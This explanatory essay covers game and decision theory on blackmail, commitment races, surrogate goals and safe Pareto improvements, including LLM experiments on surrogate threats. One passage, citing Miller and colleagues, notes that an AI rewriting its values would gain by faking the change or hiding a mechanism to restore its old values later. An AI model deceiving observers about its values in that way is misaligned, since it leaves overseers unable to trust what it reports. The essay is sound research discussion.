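| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Stays silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Stays silent | Stays silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Stays silent | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |

The Baron compares his tactics by working out the Countess's best reply to each one, assuming that she knows which he has adopted and treats it as a fact she can't change. Only blackmail makes her pay, so he chooses it, and she pays.

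Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage, because she fills the opaque box by a fixed rule and the agent can only respond to it. Two people can't both hold this position over each other, because each would have to treat the other's choice as settled while also working out how the other would respond to his or her own.

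As long as the Countess is certain to pay, it doesn't matter how much carrying out the threat would hurt the Baron, because he never has to do it. Armstrong has him add that he will also burn down his own palace and sell his children into slavery.

### When the Countess commits

Now suppose the Countess has the advantage, and the Baron treats her policy as fixed. She chooses never to pay. Blackmail would then get him −100 and silence 0, so he stays silent. She ends up with 0, her best result in the table.

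If the Baron commits to blackmail and the Countess commits to refusing, and neither learns of the other's commitment in time, he reveals the affair and they both get −100, even though either commitment would have won against someone who responded to it.

She can protect herself with a weaker commitment. Write *r* for the probability that she refuses. If he blackmails her, he gets on average

(1 − *r*) × 10 − *r* × 100 = 10 − 110*r*.

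The Baron gets 0 by leaving her alone, so he expects no gain from blackmail once *r* is at least 1/11, or about 9%. This is proportionate refusal applied to blackmail. He also shouldn't add the palace to his threat, because if he would lose 1,000 instead of 100 by carrying it out, a refusal rate of 1% is enough to deter him.

The weaker commitment is much safer if some Barons ignore the Countess's policy. If she refuses one in eleven demands, she loses about 18 on average when a Baron blackmails her anyway, compared with 100 if she always refuses and 10 if she always pays. If every Baron blackmails someone who always pays, never paying is better than always paying only if fewer than 10% of Barons would ignore her policy. Refusing slightly more than one demand in eleven is better than always paying as long as fewer than 55% would.

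One reader of Armstrong's post noticed that the Countess can also blackmail the Baron, since the secret would hurt him just as much. Suppose that each has $50 and would pay all but $20 of their money to keep the secret. The Baron takes $30 from the Countess, which leaves him with $80. She then demands $60, he demands $60 back, and so on. Both can foresee that this will only waste their time, but that doesn't determine who should give up first.

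Yudkowsky objected to part of Armstrong's account. He said that a Countess who reasons in a certain way can be blackmailed, but that nothing forces her to reason that way, and she could decide not to pay whatever the Baron does. He thought the most likely answer was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Another participant replied that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that reliably did this.

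The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people who can't deceive each other share a desert island. One always carries out his threats. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he uses it to make the other work as his slave. The slave ends this by becoming someone who always ignores threats. The two commitments coexist without harm until the master forgets about the change one day and demands a coconut, threatening to blow them both up. The slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to refuse to hand over the coconut.

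### A prisoners' dilemma with nuclear weapons

Armstrong next had the pair play a prisoners' dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Under standard game theory, both defect.

The Baron's advantage now helps them both. He commits to copying whatever the Countess does, so she gets 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. She cooperates, and they both get 3. Any other tactic would lead her to defect.

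Armstrong then gave each player a nuclear bomb, and setting off either one is infinitely bad for both. The Baron commits himself to defecting if the other player cooperates and to setting off his bomb if she does anything else. She cooperates because the alternative is destruction. She gets nothing, and he gets 5, the most anyone can get from this game. Without the bombs, the most he could do was make her cooperate in return for his own cooperation.

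This result depends on her being certain to comply. In Yudkowsky's version of the game, each player's payoff from a nuclear explosion is −100 instead of negative infinity. If she defies the threat with probability *r*, the Baron gets 5 − 105*r* on average, but he would get 3 by copying her. The threat is therefore not worthwhile if she defies it more than 1.9% of the time. If the loss were infinite, any chance of defiance would make the threat not worthwhile.

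A reader also objected that Armstrong had assumed away most of the difficulty, since it is very hard to convince anyone that you will do something you would clearly rather not do. This objection is reasonable for people but weaker for computer programs that can read each other's code, which is how Armstrong modelled the pair.

### An opponent who doesn't look

So far, the Baron has considered how the Countess would respond before committing himself. An opponent who commits without considering her response is harder to deal with. Writers on this subject call such an opponent a rock, because nothing his victim would do influences him.

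The usual example is a rock with "$9" painted on it as its demand in a game where two players divide $10 and get nothing if their demands are incompatible. An agent who takes the rock's demand as given will accept $1, since that is better than nothing. The rock "gets" $9, so critics have argued that it is more rational than an FDT agent. One defender of the theory answered that a real rock doesn't want money and can't win anything. If someone painted the rock and collects the $9, that person is the real opponent, and painted it because they expected people to give in.

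If a boulder rolls toward your car, you should swerve, and an FDT agent would, because the boulder would have come however the driver was going to respond. But as a critic pointed out, this gives agents a reason to pass themselves off as part of nature. A company can do something similar by having customers deal with an employee who has no authority to negotiate. Supporters of FDT reply that a customer should treat the employee as part of the company, which is good advice when she can tell that he acts for it.

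For the Countess, the question is whether to make an exception for a Baron who would blackmail her regardless of her response. Her three main policies have these results:

| | She always pays | She never pays | She pays only a Baron who commits blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron who looks first | 10, −10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Baron who commits blindly | 10, −10 | −100, −100 | 10, −10 |

The Baron gains from being blind only if she makes an exception for blind Barons. If she always pays, he does equally well by looking, and if she never pays, looking saves him from a loss of 100. But once she faces a blind Baron, making the exception saves her 90.

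She should therefore consider how many more Barons would make themselves blind if she made the exception. If 5% are blind when she never pays, she loses 5 on average. If the exception raised their share above 50%, she would lose more than 50% × 10 = 5, so making it would be worse. In general, the exception is worthwhile unless it makes blind blackmailers more than ten times as common.

A defender deciding whether to retaliate has less reason than a blackmailer's target to make an exception for opponents who committed blindly. In the deterrence game, sparing such attackers saves her only 20 per attack, so the exception makes her worse off if it increases the number of these attacks by more than a fifth. An agent following FDT may therefore pay a blind blackmailer but retaliate against a blind attacker.

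### A bully who destroys rocks

Yudkowsky claims that nobody would threaten a rock. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a question posted on LessWrong on 12 May 2025, describes a bully who poses a problem for this claim. He demands that his victims cooperate while he defects. When a victim has made herself like a rock by committing to always defect, he presses Nuke to warn the others.

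The questioner says that the bully has turned the game into Hawk/Dove, another name for Chicken, and has become a rock that always plays Hawk. The questioner asks whether an agent like Yudkowsky's should give in or also play Hawk, which would destroy both players. Nobody had replied by December 2025.

Yudkowsky's claim included an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. The bully falls under this exception, so the claim is no help in deciding how to deal with him.

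The bully gets 1 if he and a rock both defect and −100 if he presses Nuke, so destroying a rock lowers his payoff by 101. He gets 5 from each victim who gives in, which is 4 more than he would get if she became a rock. For his plan to make sense, he therefore needs at least 26 victims to give in for every rock he destroys. If more than about 3.8% of his victims refuse, he would do better to stop threatening people and accept mutual defection.

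A single victim can't change this. If the bully's policy is fixed and no other victim's choice depends on hers, she gets 0 by giving in and −100 by refusing, so under FDT she should give in. But suppose one victim in 20 uses the same decision procedure as she does, and the bully knows this. If that procedure outputs "refuse", he has no reason to start bullying. Whether she should refuse therefore depends on how many other victims use her procedure and whether the bully learned this before he committed himself.

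### Commitment races

If the first player to commit wins, both have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could lead agents to make disastrous commitments before they have thought enough. He is concerned with agents he calls consequentialists, who look only at the expected consequences of their acts and don't care whether someone's past bullying created the choice they face. He describes them as bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and as cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

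Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the other agent when it chooses, not on clock time. If one agent binds itself on Monday and another, which hasn't heard of this, binds itself on Friday, each has committed before learning of the other's commitment. Both are therefore first, and their commitments may conflict. An agent can also lose its chance to go first by working out what the other will do, because it has then in effect seen the other's commitment and may feel compelled to adapt to it.

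A reader had objected to Armstrong's story that a program's code already determines how it would respond to everything, so it makes no sense to ask when the program committed itself. Kokotajlo can accept this, because a program may still have to decide how much to learn about others before it settles what it will do.

His main example involves two AI systems that both want to be fair. Each thinks briefly about game theory and then modifies itself to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other defines it using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each believes the other is bullying it.

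These two standards of fairness can lead to different divisions of the same money. Suppose two people can divide $10 if they agree, and otherwise get nothing. One of them could use the whole $10, but the other can't use more than $5. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get, so the first gets $6.67 and the second gets $3.33. If each insists on the standard that gives them more, their demands add up to $11.67, and both sincerely believe that they are resisting an unfair demand.

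Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may not see this danger coming, because they want to commit before they have done all the thinking that would reveal it. If they think longer, the other side may commit first. He compares their position to a game in which both players would gain by waiting, but each gains by moving slightly before the other.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas a program might only have to change its code. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it is fortunate that she couldn't make such threats binding. Kokotajlo resolved to become updateless when he first heard of it, and he writes that he is now glad he couldn't really commit to anything then. He labelled his claims as weakly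 held and wasn't certain that the problem was a big one.

A player can resist an opponent's early commitment by not finding out about it. In Chicken, a driver can throw her steering wheel out of the window to show that she can't swerve. A commenter suggested that the other driver could counter this by wearing a blindfold. If he can't see what she has done, she gains nothing by doing it. But if both wear blindfolds and each guesses that the other will swerve, they crash.

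*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, relied on a similar idea. It originally argued that a superintelligent AI (ASI) could easily resist influence from others by not simulating them until it had committed itself. Four days after posting the essay, its writer reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but still thought the proposal might work in a more limited way, by stopping a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

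### Threatener and target face the same choice

The advice never to give in to threats assumes that the threatener will adapt to the target. But the threatener can reason in the same way as the target. She wants to commit to refusing whatever he does, so that he will give up, and he wants to commit to carrying out his threat if she refuses, so that she will give in.

In the Baron's game, the Baron and the Countess are in almost identical positions. Suppose the Baron must choose between committing blindly and leaving her alone. If the chance that she gives in is *y*, committing gets him 10*y* − 100(1 − *y*), which is more than the 0 he gets by leaving her alone when *y* is above 90.9%. The Countess must choose between refusing blindly and paying, which would cost her 10. Refusing is better for her if the chance that he backs down is above 90%. Each should commit if sufficiently confident that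 the other won't, and FDT's formula gives the Countess no advantage for being the victim.

Anthony DiGiovanni discusses this symmetry in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident and unconvincing.

Other differences between the two sides may break the symmetry. Several targets of the same bully might refuse together, which would make threats unprofitable. A threatener like the Baron also loses more from a refusal than he could gain from the threat. But a threatener with little to lose has less reason to back down, and he may find it easier than his target does to stay ignorant of what the other will do. Which of these considerations matters most isn't obvious and probably varies from case to case.

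### Does being updateless help?

An updateless agent seems well placed to avoid such conflicts, because she chooses a policy for every possible opponent before she meets any of them. She can plan to yield to natural boulders, refuse ordinary blackmailers and cooperate with agents like herself. She never regrets learning something, since she can always respond as her earlier self would have wanted.

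Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that updatelessness only moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, when an agent must decide which information her later acts will depend on. In a game of Chicken, if her response depends on what her opponent does, she can avoid a crash with someone who won't yield, but others can then exploit her by refusing to yield. If her response doesn't depend on what he does, nobody can exploit her in this way, but she will crash into anyone with the same policy. According to Soto, no single rule for making this trade-off works for every agent, because the best choice depends on what the agent believed at the start.

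The earlier game of Chicken, with its payoffs of 5 for going straight against a driver who swerves, −1 for swerving and −100 for a crash, shows how this can go wrong. Two flexible drivers toss a coin, which is worth 2 to each. Before the drivers meet, each thinks there is a probability *p* that the other is flexible and will yield to a commitment. Each expects to get

- 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) from committing to go straight;
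- 2*p* − (1 − *p*) from staying flexible.

Commitment looks better if *p* is above about 97.1%. Suppose that both drivers start out 98% confident that the other is flexible. Given these beliefs, each should commit, since the expected payoff is 2.9 instead of 1.94. Both commit, and they crash because each was wrong about the other. Each followed the policy that looked best in advance, and that policy was to keep going whatever they later learned about the other driver.

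Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless some perverse opponent would punish her for knowing something. Soto agreed that this describes updatelessness correctly and is what an agent should want if she only cares about doing well by her starting beliefs. But he worries that two agents with different starting beliefs will choose policies that clash.

A commenter suggested that an agent should learn from calculations in the ordinary way and be updateless only about what she observes. She would then have no reason to avoid thinking, so commitment races would end sensibly. Soto answered that others might not adopt the same restriction. An agent who expected her to yield after thinking about him would have a reason to make up his mind before thinking about her.

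Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. Soto compares beating a human at Go with beating a copy of yourself. As you get better, the human becomes easier to beat but the copy doesn't. Smarter agents may find better ways to cooperate, but they may also find better ways to get slightly more than their share, and he sees no general reason why their ability to cooperate should grow faster. The comparison is imperfect because only one player can win at Go, whereas both drivers want to avoid a crash.

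### The case against rewarding blind commitment

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Under proportionate refusal, someone who demands $6 out of $10 gets slightly less than his fair $5 on average, no matter when he committed, so agents have no reason to race to commit first.

He also rejects the idea that either the more sophisticated reasoner or the one who thinks less should end up with $9. He invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two highly intelligent agents who understood each other would be stuck defecting in a prisoners' dilemma, and he recommends similar doubt about commitment races.

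Kokotajlo replied that he largely agrees about agents who deserve to be called rational. He doesn't define Yudkowsky's policy as consequentialist, because it sometimes turns down $4 and gets nothing. He worries that people may build AI systems that follow CDT or ordinary game theory, or that a system may commit itself early, while it still reasons badly. He also pointed out that exploiting others is attractive only if one expects to meet people who give in. If most agents have evolved or learned defences against bullies, a bully mainly gets into fights.

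Soto objected that a stubborn opponent can use Yudkowsky's method against him. Suppose the opponent believes that he deserves $6. He could punish anyone who thinks $5 is fair just enough that they would do better to adopt his standard. Yudkowsky would refuse to adapt, and he said that an opponent who tried this would only hurt himself. Soto answered that Yudkowsky would lose money as well. The method discourages opponents who want to do as well as possible against it, but not opponents who are trying to influence Yudkowsky's policy.

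Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, was also less confident than Yudkowsky. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's policy for one game into a general decision theory. He thought there might be no clean solution, and that clever agents might just race as well as they could while trading and cooperating where possible. Yudkowsky acknowledged a basic structural issue that he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had described what a solution should look like without deriving one from first principles.

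### Programs that can read each other's code

Mathematicians and computer scientists have settled some parts of this dispute by studying games in which each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other before they move. An equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

Suppose both players in the prisoners' dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. But it is fragile, because one extra space in either text would make both programs defect.

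*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Yudkowsky and several colleagues, removes this fragility. Its simplest program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. He proved that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, both programs would find a proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The programs can prove this much, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that both cooperate, and they therefore cooperate.

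These results don't carry over to bargaining. Suppose two programs read each other's code and then each asks for a whole number of dollars. If the requests total $10 or less, each player gets what their program asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Consider a program that always makes the best reply to a fixed demand. It asks for $1 against a program that always asks for $9, so anyone who faces it can get $9 by submitting that program. Two copies of the best-reply program therefore can't be in equilibrium, because a player who gets less than $9 would do better by switching to the fixed demand, and $10 isn't enough to give both players $9.

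So no program that always plays its best response to a rock can be in equilibrium with itself in this game. This supports Yudkowsky's view that an agent should sometimes refuse a rock's demand, even though refusing looks wasteful. It doesn't show how often she should refuse or what she should regard as fair.

A second short proof shows why fairness remains a problem. Suppose both players submit the same program. If the two submitted texts are identical, it demands $7 for player 1 and $3 for player 2, and if they differ, it demands all $10 for the player who submitted it. Neither player can gain by submitting something else, because the other's program would then demand all $10. The same proof works for $5 and $5 or for $9 and $1. Reading each other's code lets the players secure any of these splits, but it doesn't determine which one they should choose. They also have to write their programs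 before they can read each other's, so they can still race or clash at that stage.

Most of the larger claims are still conjectures. Nobody in these debates has produced a formal version of FDT or UDT in which an agent provably refuses threats from other capable agents. When someone asked for one, a participant recalled Yudkowsky calling it an open problem. The claim that capable agents will settle on compatible standards of fairness is also a conjecture. Soto and Kokotajlo have described how conflicts could arise but haven't proved that they are likely.

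Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to make clashing commitments less harmful. One proposal requires a delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each agent can confirm or withdraw its commitment, and can make this choice depend on what the others decide. Two drivers who had both promised to go straight would then have a chance to notice that their promises clash. The delay helps only if everyone accepts it, and its designers recognise that agents may race over the final decision instead. Other researchers would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to wiser future agents and concentrate on limiting the damage when bargaining fails. One way to do this is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless for threats to target in place of what it really cares about.

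## Can an agent change its values to blunt threats?

An agent may be able to protect itself from threats by changing what it wants while keeping its decision theory. One proposal is to come to hate giving in and let everyone know, which is meant to prevent threats. Another is to adopt a surrogate goal, which means coming to care about something harmless so that people threaten that instead and do less damage if they carry out the threat.

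*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that suits both proposals. Bob owns a business, and an AI agent makes some of his decisions. His rival Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. Suppose leaving would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $200, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000.

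| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Alice makes a threat and the agent gives in | 200 | −200 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the advertisements | −100 | −1,000 |

Suppose also that Alice always does what she said she would, but the agent sometimes thinks she is bluffing and gives in only 70% of the time. Alice then gains an average of 70% × 200 − 30% × 100 = 110 from making the threat. Bob loses an average of 70% × 200 + 30% × 1,000 = 440, of which 300 comes from the threats she carries out.

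### Learning to hate giving in

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI system that rewrites its own utility function to get better treatment from others. They extend computer scientist Steve Omohundro's suggestion that such a system might deter attackers by adding a desire for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, to promises, bargaining and blackmail. For instance, the system could assign a large disutility to ever giving in to a blackmailer. For Bob's agent, a penalty of more than 800 would be enough, because giving in would then be worse than losing $1,000. If Alice knows about the penalty, she expects to lose $100 by making the threat, so she doesn't make it.

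According to Miller and colleagues, a system will usually make such a change only if it expects the change to serve its *old* utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe what it wants. The last condition is hard to meet. The system would do better if it could fake the change, so others will suspect it of pretending, or of hiding a mechanism that will later restore its old values. It may have to rewrite its code in a form that outsiders can easily check. It also can't rely on its reputation as easily as a person can, because it has less to lose by breaking a promise if it can win back trust by changing its values again.

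Alice can change her values too, by coming to hate backing down. If she and Bob both change before either learns about the other, they clash as in a commitment race, and she loses $100 while he loses $1,000. Miller and colleagues give a similar example in which two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents get nothing.

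The agent also needs a definition of what it is supposed to hate. Miller and colleagues warn that "blackmail" is hard to define. A negotiator who insists on $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but it is hard to say how he differs from one who reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An agent that hated every concession couldn't buy coffee or bribe an enemy to become an ally, even when that would be well worth the money. The tests for telling threats from fair refusals are of limited help, because they depend on what a fair share is or what the other party would otherwise have done, and someone would have to write the answer into the utility function.

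One change of values can also lead to another that the agent would originally have dreaded. In an example from the same paper, a system that wants only paperclips allies with one that wants only thumbtacks, and they seal the alliance by both coming to value the two products equally. A powerful third system then threatens war unless they both learn to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. They agree because peace will produce enough extra thumbtacks to make the change look good by their mixed values. The first system chose each change, but it now hates the only thing it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues suggest that its first change should have included a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original values.

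### Giving people something harmless to threaten

An agent with a surrogate goal can still give in to threats. For example, Bob could tell his agent to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn $100 unless Bob leaves the market. The agent gives in as often as before, but when it refuses, Alice burns the $100 and Bob loses nothing.

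| Alice's threat | Her average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| To run advertisements | 110 | 440 |
| To burn money | 110 | 140 |

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center, which researches conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann named the idea and first published it in a 2017 blog post. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that wants to survive and might receive death threats. The agent acquires a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, hoping that people will threaten to make one instead of threatening to kill it.

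Such spheres practically never occur, so the new aversion shouldn't interfere with the agent's other plans. For more safety, the agent could object to a sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. But then it has to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which again requires a definition of blackmail. In a bolder version, the agent becomes averse to something it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that comes to hate green paperclips, so that its enemies will make paperclips to hurt it. Baumann thinks this version would be especially fragile.

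### Why the threatener might go along with it

Alice gains 110 on average from either threat, so she has no reason to object to the surrogate goal. Baumann calls this kind of change threatener-neutral. If Bob instead came to hate giving in, the change would be hostile, because it would deprive Alice of the 110. She might respond by punishing agents that make this change, or by committing herself before they can make it. The punishment would have to hurt Bob's real interests, since an agent that hasn't yet changed cares about nothing else. Baumann thinks hostile measures may still be worth taking, but he suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for them falls on the surrogate.

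Bob also doesn't need to know how strong Alice's position is. To pay her to go away, he would have to work out that her threat is worth 110 to her. The surrogate goal makes him no worse off whether the agent gives in to 50% of threats or 90%, as long as it treats both kinds of threat alike.

But Bob now has a reason to make his agent tougher, since refusing no longer hurts him. If the agent gave in to only 30% of threats to burn money, Alice would lose 10 on average by making one, and she would go back to threatening advertisements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. As one safeguard, it considers requiring an agent to demand no more than it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part. The order of events may matter too, because an agent has something to lose from being stubborn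 only if it adopts the surrogate, and so minds the burning of money, before it decides how stubborn to be.

### Why the threatener might ignore it

Alice will switch to threatening to burn money only if she believes the agent really minds. If she thinks it would give in to 60% of such threats, she expects to gain 80 from threatening to burn money and 110 from threatening to run the advertisements, so she threatens to run the advertisements. She has reason to doubt that the agent minds, because Bob would benefit from pretending. And once the agent has changed, it would rather keep its new goal secret, because revealing it would invite threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start.

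The Center's agenda proposes compensating the threatener for her doubts by making the surrogate slightly cheaper to threaten. If threatening to burn $90 works as well as threatening to spend $100 on advertisements, Alice gains 140 − 27 = 113 on average and has a small reason to switch to the surrogate, while Bob still loses 140.

A harder problem is that the two threats may not cost the same to carry out, and Bob may not know by how much they differ. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) studies threateners who have private information about these costs, such as the effect on their reputation. Suppose the advertisements would also bring Alice $60 in new business, so that running them costs her a net $40. Her usual threat is then worth 140 − 12 = 128, and she ignores the surrogate.

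The difference can also be in the opposite direction, which leaves Bob worse off. Suppose the advertisements would expose Alice to a lawsuit, which raises their cost to $500. She would lose 10 on average by threatening to run them, so without the surrogate goal she would leave Bob alone. Burning money is legal, so the surrogate gives her a threat worth 110, and Bob loses 140 instead of nothing. Baumann recommends choosing a surrogate whose cost to the threatener rises and falls with the cost of the original threat, but he admits this is difficult.

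A threatener who wants to apply as much pressure as possible may threaten both goals at once. Baumann proposes making the surrogate open-ended, so that a larger sphere is worse than a smaller one and the threatener can raise the stakes without adding a death threat. Other people's goals also matter, because a threat to kill someone puts pressure on her relatives too, while a platinum sphere upsets only her unless her whole family adopts the same surrogate.

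The agent might also undo the change to its values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that the new values would not be stable. An agent that hates platinum spheres has a reason to find a surrogate for the spheres, or to stop hating them so that nobody can use them against it. Baumann replies that the agent would also have to value keeping its new utility function, and he doesn't think the problem is insurmountable.

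### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off and at least one person better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, made the idea behind surrogate goals more general and more precise. In their model, the players hand a game to representatives, such as lawyers or software agents, and can't predict how the representatives will play it. Write Π(*G*) for whatever outcome the representatives reach in game *G*. A different game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if every player is certain to do at least as well from Π(*G*′) as from Π(*G*). (This definition also counts a change that makes no difference to anyone.)

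In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each sends a commission that can demand the desert or yield it.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs if both countries bring their armies. Either could come unarmed, but an armed country would invade an unarmed one, so each does better with an army whatever the other does. The two parliaments now agree to forbid their commissions to use armies and to have them value a clash between two unarmed demands at −3 for each country, the same as war. The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But a clash of unarmed demands is actually worth 1 to each country, so both are better off by 4 wherever there would have been a war, and otherwise nothing changes.

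The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The parliaments can accept the new instructions without knowing how often the commissions would go to war or how much the change would help. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, there would be a war in one case out of 16, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

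Each parliament has to make its instructions depend on the other's, since otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. A surrogate goal is closer to what Oesterheld and Conitzer call a unilateral improvement, in which only one side changes its instructions. They argue that even a player who is the only one able to commit may have reason not to simply commit to getting his own way, because others may already be committed to resisting such tactics. They note that a sense of fairness and an instinct for retribution seem to commit many people to such resistance. An opponent's vengefulness therefore gives a player reason to prefer a change that leaves the opponent no worse off.

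A safe improvement also avoids arguments about who would have won. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that two drivers in a game of Chicken won't agree to toss a coin if each expects the other to swerve. They propose that each driver instead write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, which a prior agreement converts into moves and payments. In their example, a crash costs each driver 9. One driver can also concede, which gives her 0 and the other driver 8, but she would never do this unpaid because swerving is always better. By sharing those 8 units, the drivers can move every payoff halfway towards 5. A crash then costs each driver 2 instead of 9, a driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1, and the one who dares still gets 5. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements substantially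 more common and larger.

The parties could still disagree about *which* safe improvement to adopt, and so face the original bargaining problem again. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that keep their original demands but renegotiate if those demands would lead to a bad outcome. For instance, they might agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. According to the Center's agenda, this work shows that agents will individually prefer such programs, but only under assumptions about the agents' beliefs that need more study. One assumption is that an agent doesn't expect the other side to bargain harder against those who offer to renegotiate.

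### Experiments with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what were, as far as they knew, the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make large language models (LLMs) respond to threats to burn money as they do to ordinary threats. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which date from 2023 and 2024.

GPT-4 generated 101 scenarios, which were then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

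They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** One prompt asks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, a second has the model rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten version.
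- **Three steps with fine-tuning.** This is the same, except that extra training improves the rewriting.

The three-step method hides the surrogate goal from the model while it decides how to respond. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model might be less inclined to give in if it knew that the threat could do no real harm. Alice has the same doubt about Bob's agent.

The main test compared a model's chance of giving in to a surrogate threat with its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one, based on 20 responses per scenario. It measures similarity, so it doesn't give a simple success rate. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting did much worse. The ranking was consistent across models, although Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite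 so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

They then looked for side effects. An agent with this surrogate goal might, for instance, waste money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 further scenarios, the model could prevent money from burning when nobody was making a threat. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not change how likely the model was to do so.

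| Method | Approximate change in that chance |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't affect GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it changes a model's behaviour only after detecting a surrogate threat.

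The results show that a model can imitate the required pattern of responses, but the setting was artificial. In early trials some models never gave in to anything, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers wrote instructions to correct both habits. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments also included no threatener, so they don't show whether one would switch to the surrogate.

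### Would an FDT or UDT agent make either change?

An FDT agent gains little from hating to give in, because it already refuses when refusing prevents enough threats. Alice benefits from threatening only if the agent gives in more than a third of the time, so a policy of giving in less often deters her if she can predict it. Hatred of giving in, like pride, would make the agent refuse even in cases where refusing doesn't prevent enough threats. An FDT agent doesn't need to enjoy carrying out threats either. It might still adopt such values if others could inspect its utility function more easily than how it makes decisions.

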